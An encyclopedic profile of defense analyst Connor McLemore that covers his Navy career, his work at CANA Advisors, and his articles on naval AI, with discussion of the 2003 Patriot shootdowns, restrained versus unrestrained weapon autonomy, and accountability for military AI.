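# Connor McLemore: from US Navy officer to defense analyst, and his work on military AI

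## Career in the Navy and at CANA Advisors

Connor McLemore is an American operations research analyst and retired US Navy officer. He works for CANA Advisors, a small private analytics firm in Northern Virginia whose clients are mostly military. He co-wrote three articles on military AI for War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security: *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence in Naval Warfare* (2018), with Hans Lauzen; *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), with Eric Jimenez; and *The Devil You Know* (2019), with Charles Clark, which drew on a chapter for Tangredi and Galdorisi's *AI at War* (2021). At the time, he was still in the Navy, as a lieutenant commander on the staff that assesses what it should buy. All three articles end with a notice that the views are the writers' own and not the Navy's.

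### Twenty years in the Navy

Most public information about McLemore's naval career comes from short biographies, which speakers and contributors generally write themselves. The fullest is INFORMS's *Connor McLemore* (2024), a speaker page from the analytics conference of the main professional society for operations research. The biographies are consistent about his posts and degrees but contain very few dates.

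He flew in the E-2C Hawkeye as a naval flight officer, an aviator who operates an aircraft's sensors, weapons or communications rather than piloting it. The Hawkeye is a twin-engined propeller plane that flies from aircraft carriers and has a large rotating radar dome on its back. Two pilots sit in front, and three flight officers work at screens behind them. The flight officers pick out ships and aircraft on radar, work out which are friendly, send the resulting picture to the rest of the fleet by radio and data link, and direct fighters toward their targets. The plane carries no weapons. Its crew has too many contacts to handle, too little time and limited bandwidth for passing on the data, problems that recur in McLemore's writing on naval AI.

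(The Navy has had another E-2C flight officer of the same surname. The Capt. McLemore on the website of Naval Information Forces is Craig McLemore, who flew from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and later moved into communications and information systems.)

Connor McLemore is also a graduate of the Navy Fighter Weapons School, better known as Topgun. Besides fighter crews, the school trains the controllers who direct fighters from the ground, from ships or from a Hawkeye. The controllers' course would be the natural one for an E-2C flight officer, though his biographies do not specify which course he took.

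He holds a master's degree in national security and strategic studies from the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, and another in operations research from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. The operations research degree set the direction of his later career.

Operations research uses mathematical models, statistics and simulation to support decisions. An analyst writes down the decision-maker's options, the limits on them and what would count as a better result. A computer then searches the options or simulates how they would play out. The tools are fairly standard. A combat modeling textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, two professors at the Naval Postgraduate School, has appendices on probability, optimization and Monte Carlo simulation, according to the school's *OR Department Publications*. Optimization means finding the best choice within the limits.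 A Monte Carlo simulation runs the same model many times with randomly drawn inputs, which gives the analyst a range of outcomes instead of a single forecast. Naval officers learn to apply these tools to fighting. Tanagela's *Developing New Tactics and Technologies in Naval Warfare* describes the studies of a typical officer on the course, who had instructors in combat models, wargaming and campaign analysis, which models a whole stretch of a war.

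McLemore appears to have co-written "Daily aircraft routing for amphibious ready groups", a 2018 paper in *Annals of Operations Research*, with E. Yakici, T. Hartman and Robert Dell, who taught operations research at the Naval Postgraduate School for many years. An amphibious ready group is a handful of ships with Marines and their aircraft aboard. Every day, somebody has to decide which helicopter carries which people and cargo to which ship, and in what order. One helicopter with ten stops can fly them in 3,628,800 different orders, even before considering fuel, seats or a second helicopter. A planner with a whiteboard will find a workable schedule but has little hope of knowing whether it is a good one. The University at Buffalo's *Dell CV* lists the co-author only as "C. McLemore", but he is probably the same person, because McLemore and Lauzen described this job in nearly the same words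 that year as one the Navy could hand to AI.

McLemore returned to the Postgraduate School in 2014 as a military assistant professor and Operations Research Program Officer, the officer responsible for the students on that course. That year he also became chair of national security applications at ProbabilityManagement.org, a nonprofit that promotes better ways of calculating with uncertain quantities, and he taught its methods to his students. His biographies don't give his thesis title or the year of either degree, but since he "returned" in 2014, he must have studied in Monterey before then. The CANA Connection Podcast's *Operational Readiness Rollup* (2020) credited him in July 2020 with more than 12 years of analytical work, so he had probably moved from flying to analysis by about 2008.

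By June 2018 McLemore was in Washington, in the Assessment Division (OPNAV N81) of the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer. The division's analysts study whether buying more ships of one type, a better missile or a sturdier radio network would change the outcome of a war against a particular opponent, and whether the same money would do more elsewhere. McLemore led a team whose studies INFORMS describes as "informing multi-billion dollar decisions". Lauzen interpreted scientific studies and wargame results there to guide investment, and Jimenez worked on campaign analysis.

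McLemore and his co-authors on the AI articles were neither engineers with a system to promote nor ethicists. Their jobs involved comparing the price of military capabilities with their usefulness in combat, and they wrote about AI in the same way, as something the Navy would have to pay for, supply with data and hold somebody responsible for.

McLemore's War on the Rocks page lists one more article from these years, about military fuel rather than AI. *The Shell Game* (2018), which he wrote with David Alderson, a professor at the Postgraduate School, opens with Pearl Harbor, where the Japanese attack left the Pacific Fleet's 4.5 million barrels of fuel untouched in open, tightly grouped tanks. McLemore and Alderson argue that American military fuel in the Pacific is still mostly stored in known places, many of them within range of an enemy's missiles. The Pentagon relies on local markets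 for much of the rest, and a war with China could close those markets overnight. Simply storing more fuel would be expensive, might leave it in the wrong place and would give the enemy another target.

McLemore and Alderson propose instead that the United States own fuel that is already at sea. Refined fuel crosses the Pacific in commercial tankers, and a cargo may change owners several times on the way. It is not unusual for a new owner to send the ship to a different port. A new trading firm, private or nearly so, would buy and sell these cargoes for the government, usually without taking delivery. In a crisis, the firm would stop selling and divert its tankers to military terminals. It would have to make money and reduce the risk of the fleet running short of fuel.

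McLemore and Alderson admit there are "many reasons this might never work" and that a rival might learn something by watching the trades. They hope an enemy would have less reason to attack foreign-flagged tankers with multinational crews. They do not ask whether the owners of those tankers would agree to sail for a military terminal once fighting had started, and without that agreement the military could not use the reserve. Still, the article is a fair example of how an operations analyst thinks. The usual questions are how much fuel to store and where, and McLemore and Alderson get further by dropping the assumption that the fuel has to stay in one place.

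McLemore most likely retired from the Navy in the last months of 2019 or the first half of 2020. None of the biographies includes a retirement date, so this estimate is based on the author notes to two of his articles. They list 18 years of service on 12 June 2018, when the article with Lauzen came out, and 19 on 23 September 2019, when the one with Clark did. If those are completed years, he joined between late September 1999 and mid-June 2000 and reached 20 years, the total that INFORMS reports, between late September 2019 and mid-June 2020. American officers normally qualify for a pension after 20 years. On 17 July 2020 the CANA Connection Podcast, the firm's own program, introduced him as a member of the CANA team.

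### CANA Advisors

CANA, the firm McLemore joined, describes itself as a woman-owned and veteran-owned small business that does analytics, operations research and supply chain work for the Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy. For the Marine Corps, it built the calculators in a logistics planning tool that estimate how much food and ground ammunition a force will need. Another CANA analyst, Walt DeGrange, had followed much the same path as McLemore. According to NC State, where he is an adviser, DeGrange spent 21 years in the Navy, served his last tour on the Postgraduate School's faculty and then became CANA's director of analytics capabilities.

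McLemore is a Principal Operations Research Analyst at CANA. He held that title in July 2020, and the INFORMS page listed it in early 2024. In April 2026 CANA still listed him with the same title, as a contact for a product called Entourage. He has remained chair at ProbabilityManagement.org while working at CANA.

Of McLemore's later work, Entourage is the closest to the naval AI he wrote about as an officer. It is a desktop program that plans defensive barriers of unmanned craft around a ship, convoy or fixed site. According to CANA's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Guide*, it searches thousands to millions of possible arrangements. The program decides where to place each craft, when to send it out and what task to give it, within limits set by communications, battery or fuel endurance, and timing. The aim is to raise the chance of destroying every attacker in a raid while using fewer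 scarce missiles. In 2018 McLemore and Lauzen had listed coordinating swarming systems among the tasks the Navy should start automating.

It is hard to tell how much of Entourage is McLemore's own work. CANA chose him to explain the algorithm on the CANA Connection Podcast in October 2024, which suggests he played a large part in it, but the guide does not name a designer. The performance claims come from the seller. The Pentagon lists the program as "Awardable" on its Tradewinds marketplace, which means a government office can buy it without holding another competition, but the listing is not evidence that any unit has used it.

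CANA is easy to confuse with CNA, a much larger and older organization. CNA (2023) describes itself as a nonprofit. It runs the Center for Naval Analyses, the Navy Department's federally funded research center, which dates from 1942. CANA LLC, which does business as CANA Advisors, is a for-profit company founded in November 2008, according to federal registration data on HigherGov, a contracting database.

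The mistake is understandable, and not only because the names are similar. CNA has a program that places its senior analysts in the office of the Chief of Naval Operations (CNA, 2024), where McLemore served in uniform. It also has a center for military AI, now called the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (CNA, 2025). An archived team page from when it was called the Center for Autonomy and AI shows seven people, including the director, Larry Lewis, and the research analyst Samuel Bendett. McLemore is not one of them, and none of his biographies mentions a post at CNA.

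### The co-authors

McLemore has written almost everything with co-authors. Lauzen, Jimenez and Clark were fellow officers at N81. Lauzen was a communications specialist who had served in surface ships. Jimenez came from nuclear submarines, which partly explains an article about Admiral Hyman Rickover, who brought nuclear power to the Navy. Clark flew helicopters and had degrees in computer science and operations research. Alderson, the co-author on fuel, now chairs the Naval Postgraduate School's *Department of Operations Research*. McLemore worked with a different group on measuring military readiness. *Military Readiness*, a page on the ProbabilityManagement.org site, collects their papers. The group includes Sam Savage, who founded that nonprofit, Shaun Doheney, who is one of two leads of the readiness group at the Military Operations Research Society, according to its *Readiness* page,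 and Philip Fahringer, a modeling engineer at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

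## Which naval tasks to automate and who should lead the work

The Navy asked for $62.5 million for AI and rapid prototyping for the 2019 budget year. In June 2018, McLemore and Lauzen complained that discussion of AI in the service had not moved beyond "we need it" to how to get it. They wrote for the people who would spend the money, and covered which jobs to give to a computer, which to leave with sailors, and what else the Navy would have to buy.

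### The test for a task

McLemore and Lauzen adapted the statistician George Box's remark about models to say that essentially all AI is wrong, but some is useful. In their view, useful AI only has to produce good enough results a little faster, better or cheaper than people do.

McLemore and Lauzen expect software to improve faster than any sailor at naval tasks with rules or patterns that people can describe in advance, that stay predictable, and that an enemy would find hard to disrupt. Their example is poker. In 2017, a program consistently beat professionals at the two-player game for the first time. Each player's cards are hidden, so the game has something like the fog of war, but its rules never change. The program could generate its own data on a vast number of hands and learn which patterns win.

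McLemore and Lauzen then imagine a competition in which the players may change the rules every hand, inventing new games. The program has not practiced for these games. A person can think through an unfamiliar game, but narrow AI, their term for systems trained for specific, anticipated tasks, cannot put the new rules in context without human help. People should therefore keep the tasks whose rules nobody can describe or predict.

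McLemore and Lauzen would use automated image recognition only where an enemy has trouble manipulating the pattern the software looks for. Before software can find a warship in a photograph, people have to sort thousands of pictures of warships for it to learn from. If an enemy then alters a ship's appearance in a way nobody anticipated, the Navy should not trust the software to recognize it.

The article tends to conflate predictable patterns with patterns that hold up when an enemy tries to change them. Warships may look the same for years in peacetime and then change in the first week of a war, when their owners have a reason to repaint them. A good peacetime record is therefore weak evidence that a recognition system will work in combat.

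### What the Navy would have to buy

McLemore and Lauzen say a naval AI system needs data sources, communication paths and databases, algorithms, and interfaces. They consider the algorithms the cheap part. Universities and companies publish methods that the Navy can adapt, and the most widely used AI software is free.

Data is expensive because the equipment that collects and carries it is expensive. A warehouse can send every scan to a data center over the internet for almost nothing, but a destroyer at sea depends on radios and data links that are slow, costly and partly manual. They often cannot exchange data with other systems, and an enemy will try to jam them.

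McLemore and Lauzen want the Navy to decide which data an application needs, and what that data will cost, before it buys the application, because one extra feature may require another stream of data. They cite an Air Force project to turn raw data into information for directing operations. The Air Force canceled it after the cost rose from $374 million to $745 million. They want the Navy to open up its old databases before moving everything to a cloud, and to own its data so that it can change contractors. They also warn that a sleek interface can hide terrible AI.

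The Navy still has the transmission problem. According to Barrett (2026), in *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI*, one of the five steps in the Navy's July 2026 data strategy is to move data off deployed ships and aircraft when communications are poor. The step before that is to capture data from sensors and weapons automatically instead of discarding it. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to pay only for the data an application needs. The Navy may now be able to afford to store everything aboard and still be unable to send it all ashore.

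### Pairing weapons with a swarm

McLemore and Lauzen wanted the Navy to start automating jobs such as pairing a ship's weapons with a swarm of incoming threats, which analysts call the weapon-target assignment problem. The analyst assigns each threat a value for the damage it would do, and each weapon a probability of stopping each threat. To score a plan, the analyst multiplies each threat's value by the chance that every weapon fired at it fails, then adds up the results. The best plan has the lowest total.

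In an invented example, a ship has two weapons and faces two threats. An incoming missile would do 10 units of damage and a drone would do 4. The ship's interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping the missile and a 90% chance of stopping the drone. Its gun has a 10% chance against the missile and 60% against the drone. An officer who starts with the most likely kill would fire the interceptor at the drone and the gun at the missile. The expected damage is then 10 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1, or 9.4. Swapping the weapons reduces it to 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4, or 4.6. If each weapon fires at one threat, there are four possible plans, and a person can check them all. With twenty weapons and ten moving threats, there are 100 billion billion.

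The matching passes McLemore and Lauzen's test. Ranges, firing rates and rounds remaining follow known rules, and they note that Navy doctrine already describes the task in detail. But an enemy can make the inputs to the calculation unreliable. A decoy that looks like a missile on radar will draw an interceptor. Nobody has measured the probability of stopping a new type of drone. Cheap drones sent ahead of the real attack can empty the ship's magazines. The article does not discuss these problems, but its test suggests dividing the job and trusting the computer more with the matching than with the identification it depends on.

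The task also does well on the four needs, mainly because it can be done aboard one ship. The radar tracks and ammunition counts are already there, so the data doesn't have to cross a radio link. McLemore and Lauzen point out that the Navy already collects the data it needs to do the pairing by hand, and they would adapt published algorithms like the ones UPS uses to route its trucks, although UPS doesn't face an enemy trying to deceive it. They expected the algorithms to produce plans about as good as the staff's, orders of magnitude faster. The interface may be harder to design than they suggest, because an officer would have only seconds to understand a plan and change it. If several ships coordinate to avoid wasting missiles on the same drone, they also need the expensive data links again.

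### What has changed since 2018

For two years after the article came out, the best-known AI results fitted its premises. Navy captain Sharif Calfee lists several in *Delivering Advanced Unmanned Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence for Naval Superiority* (2021). AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind, ranked above 99.8% of active players of the strategy game StarCraft II. In August 2020, a program by Heron Systems beat a human pilot 5–0 in simulated F-16 dogfights. Both programs learned by practicing in a simulated world with fixed rules, much as the poker program had.

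Whether anyone anticipated a task is no longer a good guide to whether a computer can do it, because of general-purpose language models. McLemore and Lauzen had written that thinking AI "exists only in science fiction", and that IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could not do the unstructured learning that a college degree takes. The same model can now write a program, summarize a report and work through a proof, without separate training for each. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, and models have improved a great deal since. A model can also start playing an invented card game when given the written rules. People can argue about whether to call this thinking.

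The article's claim about driving also looks weaker now. McLemore and Lauzen held that car autopilots could not adapt to unexpected situations without human oversight, and that the same would be true of autonomous ships and aircraft. By spring 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week on city streets with roadworks and jaywalkers. They still have a point about ships, though, because an enemy can jam a drone ship's radio and cut it off from the kind of remote advice that Waymo's staff can give its cars.

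The warning about deception has held up best. An enemy at war will not announce new rules as the players do in the invented poker game. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a Pentagon test in which eight Marines tried to reach a robot trained to detect people walking. All eight touched it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave a similar explanation for the tires Russia had been laying on its parked bombers, saying that many computer vision models struggle to recognize a plane with tires on its wings.

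Both cases involve older software, and a 2026 model might well detect a person under a box if their feet were showing. But an enemy needs only one disguise that works and will test it in private, so a high score against known disguises doesn't show that a new one would fail.

Image recognition has nevertheless become an established military use of AI. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). He added that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", because analysis is partly an art. His distinction is close to the division of labor McLemore and Lauzen proposed. However, Mitchell's report of his remarks includes no error rates and nothing about targets that are trying to hide.

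### An officer in charge

McLemore wrote his next article with Eric Jimenez for War on the Rocks in September 2018. They wanted the Chief of Naval Operations to appoint one officer accountable for getting AI into service, who would head a major organization with an AI weapons project to deliver. No individual officer had that responsibility, and the Navy's small, scientific AI projects were losing the competition for funding to established programs.

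McLemore and Jimenez took Admiral Hyman Rickover as their model. When the Navy issued a formal requirement for a nuclear-powered submarine in 1947, it had no nuclear-trained submariners or shipyards, and no nuclear industry to supply them. USS *Nautilus* got under way on nuclear power in January 1955, less than eight years later. They also cite the safety record since then of more than 6,200 reactor-years without a radiological incident.

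The new chief would need a technical background in AI and operational experience, and might be fairly junior. Rickover was a captain in 1947 and became a rear admiral only in 1953. He held a second post at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear technology, and used its authority to assign people to his program. McLemore and Jimenez hoped the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center could give a Navy AI chief similar powers.

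The chief would control the program's structure, training and admissions. Operators would study the theory of AI and then their own system, as nuclear sailors study reactors, and instructors would teach them not to trust algorithms blindly. Operators would also get special pay, like the Navy's "nuke pay", and faster promotion to keep them from leaving for industry.

The main weakness in the analogy is that the proposed AI chief would have much less power over companies than Rickover had. A submarine reactor had one government customer, so the companies that built it had to meet his demands. McLemore and Jimenez themselves expect private companies to lead in AI for the foreseeable future, and a company with millions of civilian customers can turn the Navy down. Google had just decided not to renew its Pentagon contract on Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage.

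Special pay would help less with AI than it did with reactors. Hilger, another Navy lieutenant commander who compared AI with Rickover's program in 2018, put starting salaries for the best AI graduates in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and those of senior engineers in the millions. Hilger also noted that Rickover had an admiral above him who believed in the project and fended off efforts to end it. The right officer leading an AI program would also need someone senior to protect it.

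Much of the proposal still makes sense despite these objections if the office acts as an expert buyer of commercial AI. It would test the AI, adapt it, reject it when it wasn't good enough, and train the sailors who use it. McLemore and Lauzen had asked for something similar three months earlier, when they wanted the Navy's own algorithm experts to set rules for contractors.

### Calfee's autonomy office

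Others had proposed a leader of this sort. The Naval Research Advisory Committee (2012) called for a senior advocate to lead a Navy autonomy community. In April 2018, Calfee discussed an AI office like Rickover's in the CNA podcast episode *Unmanned Systems, AI, and the U.S. Navy*. He published a detailed plan that December in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, and a longer version in 2021.

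Calfee had spent a fellowship visiting more than 50 organizations that worked on unmanned systems and interviewing well over 100 specialists. Nearly two-thirds of the organizations were researching navigation, often without working together. The fewest resources went to the AI that would control a craft on its mission and to testing such craft, although the Navy knew least about these two areas. These findings support a central office better than an analogy with the 1950s does.

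Calfee's Autonomy Project Office would have 12 divisions and produce prototypes of unmanned aircraft, ships and submarines. It would direct research at existing laboratories instead of building its own. A vice admiral would run it for eight to ten years, although admirals normally change jobs about every two years. The office would have a separate budget, and its director would report to both the Vice Chief of Naval Operations and the Navy's assistant secretary for research and acquisition. McLemore and Jimenez wanted their officer to report to the Chief of Naval Operations, and cared more about the sailors who would operate the systems.

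Calfee also cited more precedents, adding the Polaris submarine missile and the Aegis air defense system to reactors. Three successes are stronger evidence than one, though a fair test would also count the special offices that failed. The government was the customer for all three, so the objection about private firms applies here too. Calfee accepts that civilians lead in AI and would use flexible contracts to attract technology companies. The plan would still have meant taking power from many existing offices. A commentary from the Naval Postgraduate School called it a radical departure from existing roles and authorities.

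### How the Navy and the Pentagon organize AI in 2026

On 5 August 2026 the Navy made Christopher Miller the acting single manager for its robotic and autonomous systems, according to the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026). The announcement says years of practices had "dispersed accountability", which was also McLemore and Jimenez's complaint. Miller reports to the official performing the duties of under secretary, a civilian post, rather than to the Chief of Naval Operations.

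Barrett (2026) reported in *Navy removes the head of its drone program* that on the same day the Navy removed Rebecca Gassler, who had been buying its robotic systems for eight months. Rickover, by contrast, ran the reactor program for more than three decades. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, names leadership turnover as one reason the Navy has been slow to field such systems. Another is that drones have to compete for money with traditional ships, submarines and carriers. The findings date from March 2025, before the latest reorganizations, but the one about money matches what McLemore and Jimenez described in 2018.

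The official with powers most like Rickover's is the Pentagon's manager for unmanned systems. A June 2026 memo from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, created the position to manage these systems across the services, including the software for autonomy, AI and swarming. The manager reports to the deputy secretary, sets technical standards, can direct changes to the services' budgets and can stop a system from reaching the forces. The largest existing acquisition programs are exempt, as is one Navy program for unmanned surface vessels.

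Another office is largely responsible for AI that isn't part of a drone. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which McLemore and Jimenez hoped would empower a Navy chief, became part of the Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022. In fall 2026 the Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reports that the Navy adopted the term in October. The office oversees the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and intelligence. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's spokespersons would not confirm in November who was running Maven.

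Training has moved some way toward what the 2018 article proposed. In 2024 the Navy created an enlisted specialty in robotics, with an initial group it called "small and selective" (Correll, *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*, 2024). In September 2026 it opened a development center for robotic and autonomous warfare (Seapower Magazine, *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center*, 2026). McLemore and Jimenez had suggested using the Navy's existing centers of this type to help train AI operators.

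The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Each service will add its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). A separate command for fighting is consistent with Rickover's model, since he built reactors and trained their crews but did not command submarines in war. The current arrangement departs from his model because one manager buys the Navy's robots while an office outside the Navy runs the Pentagon's main AI software.

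## Trust in fast weapons and human accountability

In 2018 McLemore wanted one officer to be responsible for getting AI into the Navy. A year later, in *The Devil You Know*, he and Charles Clark took up the harder problem of who is accountable when an AI weapon kills the wrong people. They were responding to a call from the chairs of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, who had asked how the government could make sure that the public, commanders and allies trust military AI. Their opening example is the Patriot, an Army air defense system that predates modern AI and whose computer can choose a target and launch a missile at it.

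### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Clark and McLemore describe three incidents from the start of the Iraq war. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew. The next day a battery targeted an American F-16, whose pilot disabled the Patriot's radar with a missile. A week and a half later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. Clark and McLemore blame "automated mode", in which the Patriot fires without human interaction, and write that a switch to manual firing ended the incidents. Other accounts only partly support blaming automated mode, and they barely support the claim that the switch ended the incidents.

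In the Tornado's case, the battery's crew decided to fire. The computer had classified the jet, which was descending toward its base, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that the Tornado's flight path met them. The defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the jet's friend-or-foe transponder had also failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but linked this to its communications equipment. The phrase apparently meant that the battery was working without its usual links to other units, not that the computer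 fired by itself.

Automatic mode did play a direct part in White's death. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker found White's jet while searching for a ballistic missile.

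Hawley also has a different explanation for why the shootdowns stopped. The Air Force barred the Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense, and they launched nothing more in that campaign. It was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, since approval would often have taken too long. Because the units stopped firing altogether, the lack of further shootdowns is poor evidence that manual firing is safe. Clark and McLemore come close to this point when they say the change might have been impossible against a stronger enemy.

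The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, spread the blame more widely. It found that the friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in exercises, and that Patriot batteries had weak links to the rest of the air defenses. The Patriots' largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but this war involved nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. The Patriots stopped at least eight of the nine missiles but also hit two friendly aircraft, about one per 20,000 flights.

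Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, the figure would have been 1%. In 2018 McLemore thought that too much trust in AI would harm the Navy more than too little. The Patriot's record in Iraq fits that view, because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. In a large missile attack, too little trust could do more harm, and Hawley warns that operators who insisted on checking every shot could not keep up.

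### Restrained and unrestrained AI

Clark and McLemore want the military to adopt two terms for handing tasks between people and machines. Restrained AI is intentionally slowed so that people can understand its actions. Unrestrained AI may act too fast for people to understand. The same weapon can be restrained or unrestrained, depending on its orders.

In their example, the commander of a carrier group unrestrains its point defenses in a crisis and restrains them again when tensions ease. Point defenses are the short-range guns and missiles that shoot at whatever gets past the other defenses. Suppose eight missiles come over the horizon 25 kilometers away at 300 meters a second, so that they will arrive in about 83 seconds. If an officer needs 20 seconds to check each one, four will arrive unchecked. An unrestrained computer can assign weapons to all eight at once, but then no one would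 check whether a target is a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder.

The choice depends mainly on how likely an attack is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unrestrained defenses cut the chance of a raid hitting the carrier from 20% to 5%, but add a 1-in-200 chance each day of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the commander considers a hit on the carrier as bad as losing 20 aircraft, unrestraining the defenses saves the equivalent of three aircraft per raid (0.15 × 20) and loses an average of 0.005 aircraft per day. It is worth doing whenever the chance of a raid that day is above 1 in 600. The second half of the order matters because a commander who forgets to restrain the defenses for 100 days runs a 39% risk of shooting down at least one friendly aircraft.

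Clark and McLemore say no such language exists. Air defenders do have the orders "weapons free", "weapons tight" and "weapons hold", but these govern what they may shoot at, not how much the computer may decide alone. White's death supports the case for new terms more strongly than Clark and McLemore argue, because an officer gave an order whose effect depended on a mode he had forgotten or never known about. A clear order to restrain the batteries might have saved White, but so might a display showing which mode each battery was in, which new vocabulary would not provide.

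A bigger problem is that the definitions treat speed and intelligibility as the same thing. A landmine explodes far too quickly for anyone to intervene, but everybody understands what sets it off, and slowing it down would not make it easier to understand. Clark and McLemore use mines as a model of accountability. The US military in South Korea restrains their use by keeping them in fenced, marked and closely monitored fields, and it can identify who was in charge if one hurts the wrong person.

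A ship's Phalanx gun is similar. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it, with the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system, among weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades. The Phalanx fires up to 75 rounds a second, so nobody can follow its firing decisions in real time. But its crew can learn beforehand which speeds and headings will make it fire, and can make sure friendly aircraft avoid them.

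A program might spend ten minutes ranking buildings as possible targets, using a neural network with billions of parameters. An officer would have plenty of time to stop it but might still have no idea why a particular building ranked third. Neither term fits this program, because it is not too fast to understand and slowing it down would not make it understandable.

A commander needs to know separately whether there is time to stop a system and whether the crew can predict or check what it does. Limits on where and when the gun may fire are the main way to control it. The officer using the targeting program needs the evidence behind each recommendation.

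### Who answers for the weapon

Clark and McLemore argue that humans must remain accountable for what military AI does because, even if programmers give it ethical rules, it "cannot sin, tell right from wrong, experience moral injury, or suffer". A commander who delegates a task to AI therefore cannot pass the blame to it. Someone has to decide in advance what the system may do, and Clark and McLemore give this job to trained military operators instead of the companies that build it. Operators should learn the system's limits, certify it for particular missions, help design its safeguards, and then answer for its actions. For instance, a robotic aircraft trained to cross open sky might get into serious trouble in congested airspace, and its operators should know not to send it there.

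After an accident, Clark and McLemore would have investigators ask three questions:

- "Was the appropriate AI used?"
- "Was the AI employed correctly under appropriate circumstances?"
- "Did the AI take unexpected actions under the circumstances?"

The answers might show that a commander misunderstood the system, that an operator used it outside approved tactics, or that testing missed a design flaw.

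Clark and McLemore do not apply the questions to their own opening case, although they are quite useful there. One question is whether automatic mode was appropriate. Hawley traces the mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among far more aircraft, and early studies had found the mode unsuitable against them. Another question is whether the mode was used correctly. The officer's order to ready the launchers had an effect he did not intend. A third is whether the system did something unexpected, which it did when it tracked a missile that was not there.

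The three answers therefore point to the Army leaders who chose the mode, the officer on duty and the engineers. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer on duty for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight and, in his view, the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

McLemore returned to the subject in October 2019, on a panel at the Naval War College. He called accountability "the real question" and said a person who understands the system would probably have to stay "in the loop", according to the college's *US Naval War College Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. He also warned that an opponent using AI might gain an advantage if the United States slowed or simplified its own systems.

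Fast weapons seem hard to reconcile with human accountability. Nobody can approve each action of a system that acts faster than people can follow. At most, an officer can decide when to let it act on its own. McLemore suggested doing so when things are going badly and "the humans have lost situational awareness", but an officer is then least able to judge whether the circumstances suit the system. A commander could at least set the conditions for its use before the battle, when there is time to think.

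McLemore and Clark's chapter "Practical Applications of Naval AI" was published in April 2021 in the book by Tangredi and Galdorisi. In it, they call the term "artificial intelligence" misleading because algorithms only emulate human intelligence, and they warn, "Imperfect AI remains a persistent danger to its users as well as its opponents". *The Naval Review*'s reviewer of the book thought that moral objections were holding back unrestrained AI in the West, and that peacetime debates had not fully considered the disadvantages of this restraint in a war.

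### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. People normally deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. A weapon that learns may do something that its programmers, testers and commander could neither foresee nor prevent. Clark and McLemore agree that the weapon cannot be blamed either, so nobody can fairly be blamed, and an officer named in advance is only a scapegoat.

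Clark and McLemore do not discuss this objection, but their article provides the basis for a reply. They want commanders to accept "a conscious tradeoff" between the speed of unrestrained AI and the risk of mistakes. A commander who does so can foresee that mistakes of a certain kind may happen, even if she cannot foresee the particular one, and she controls whether to take the risk. An officer who lays a minefield is in the same position, because he knows that someone may step on a mine but not who it will be.

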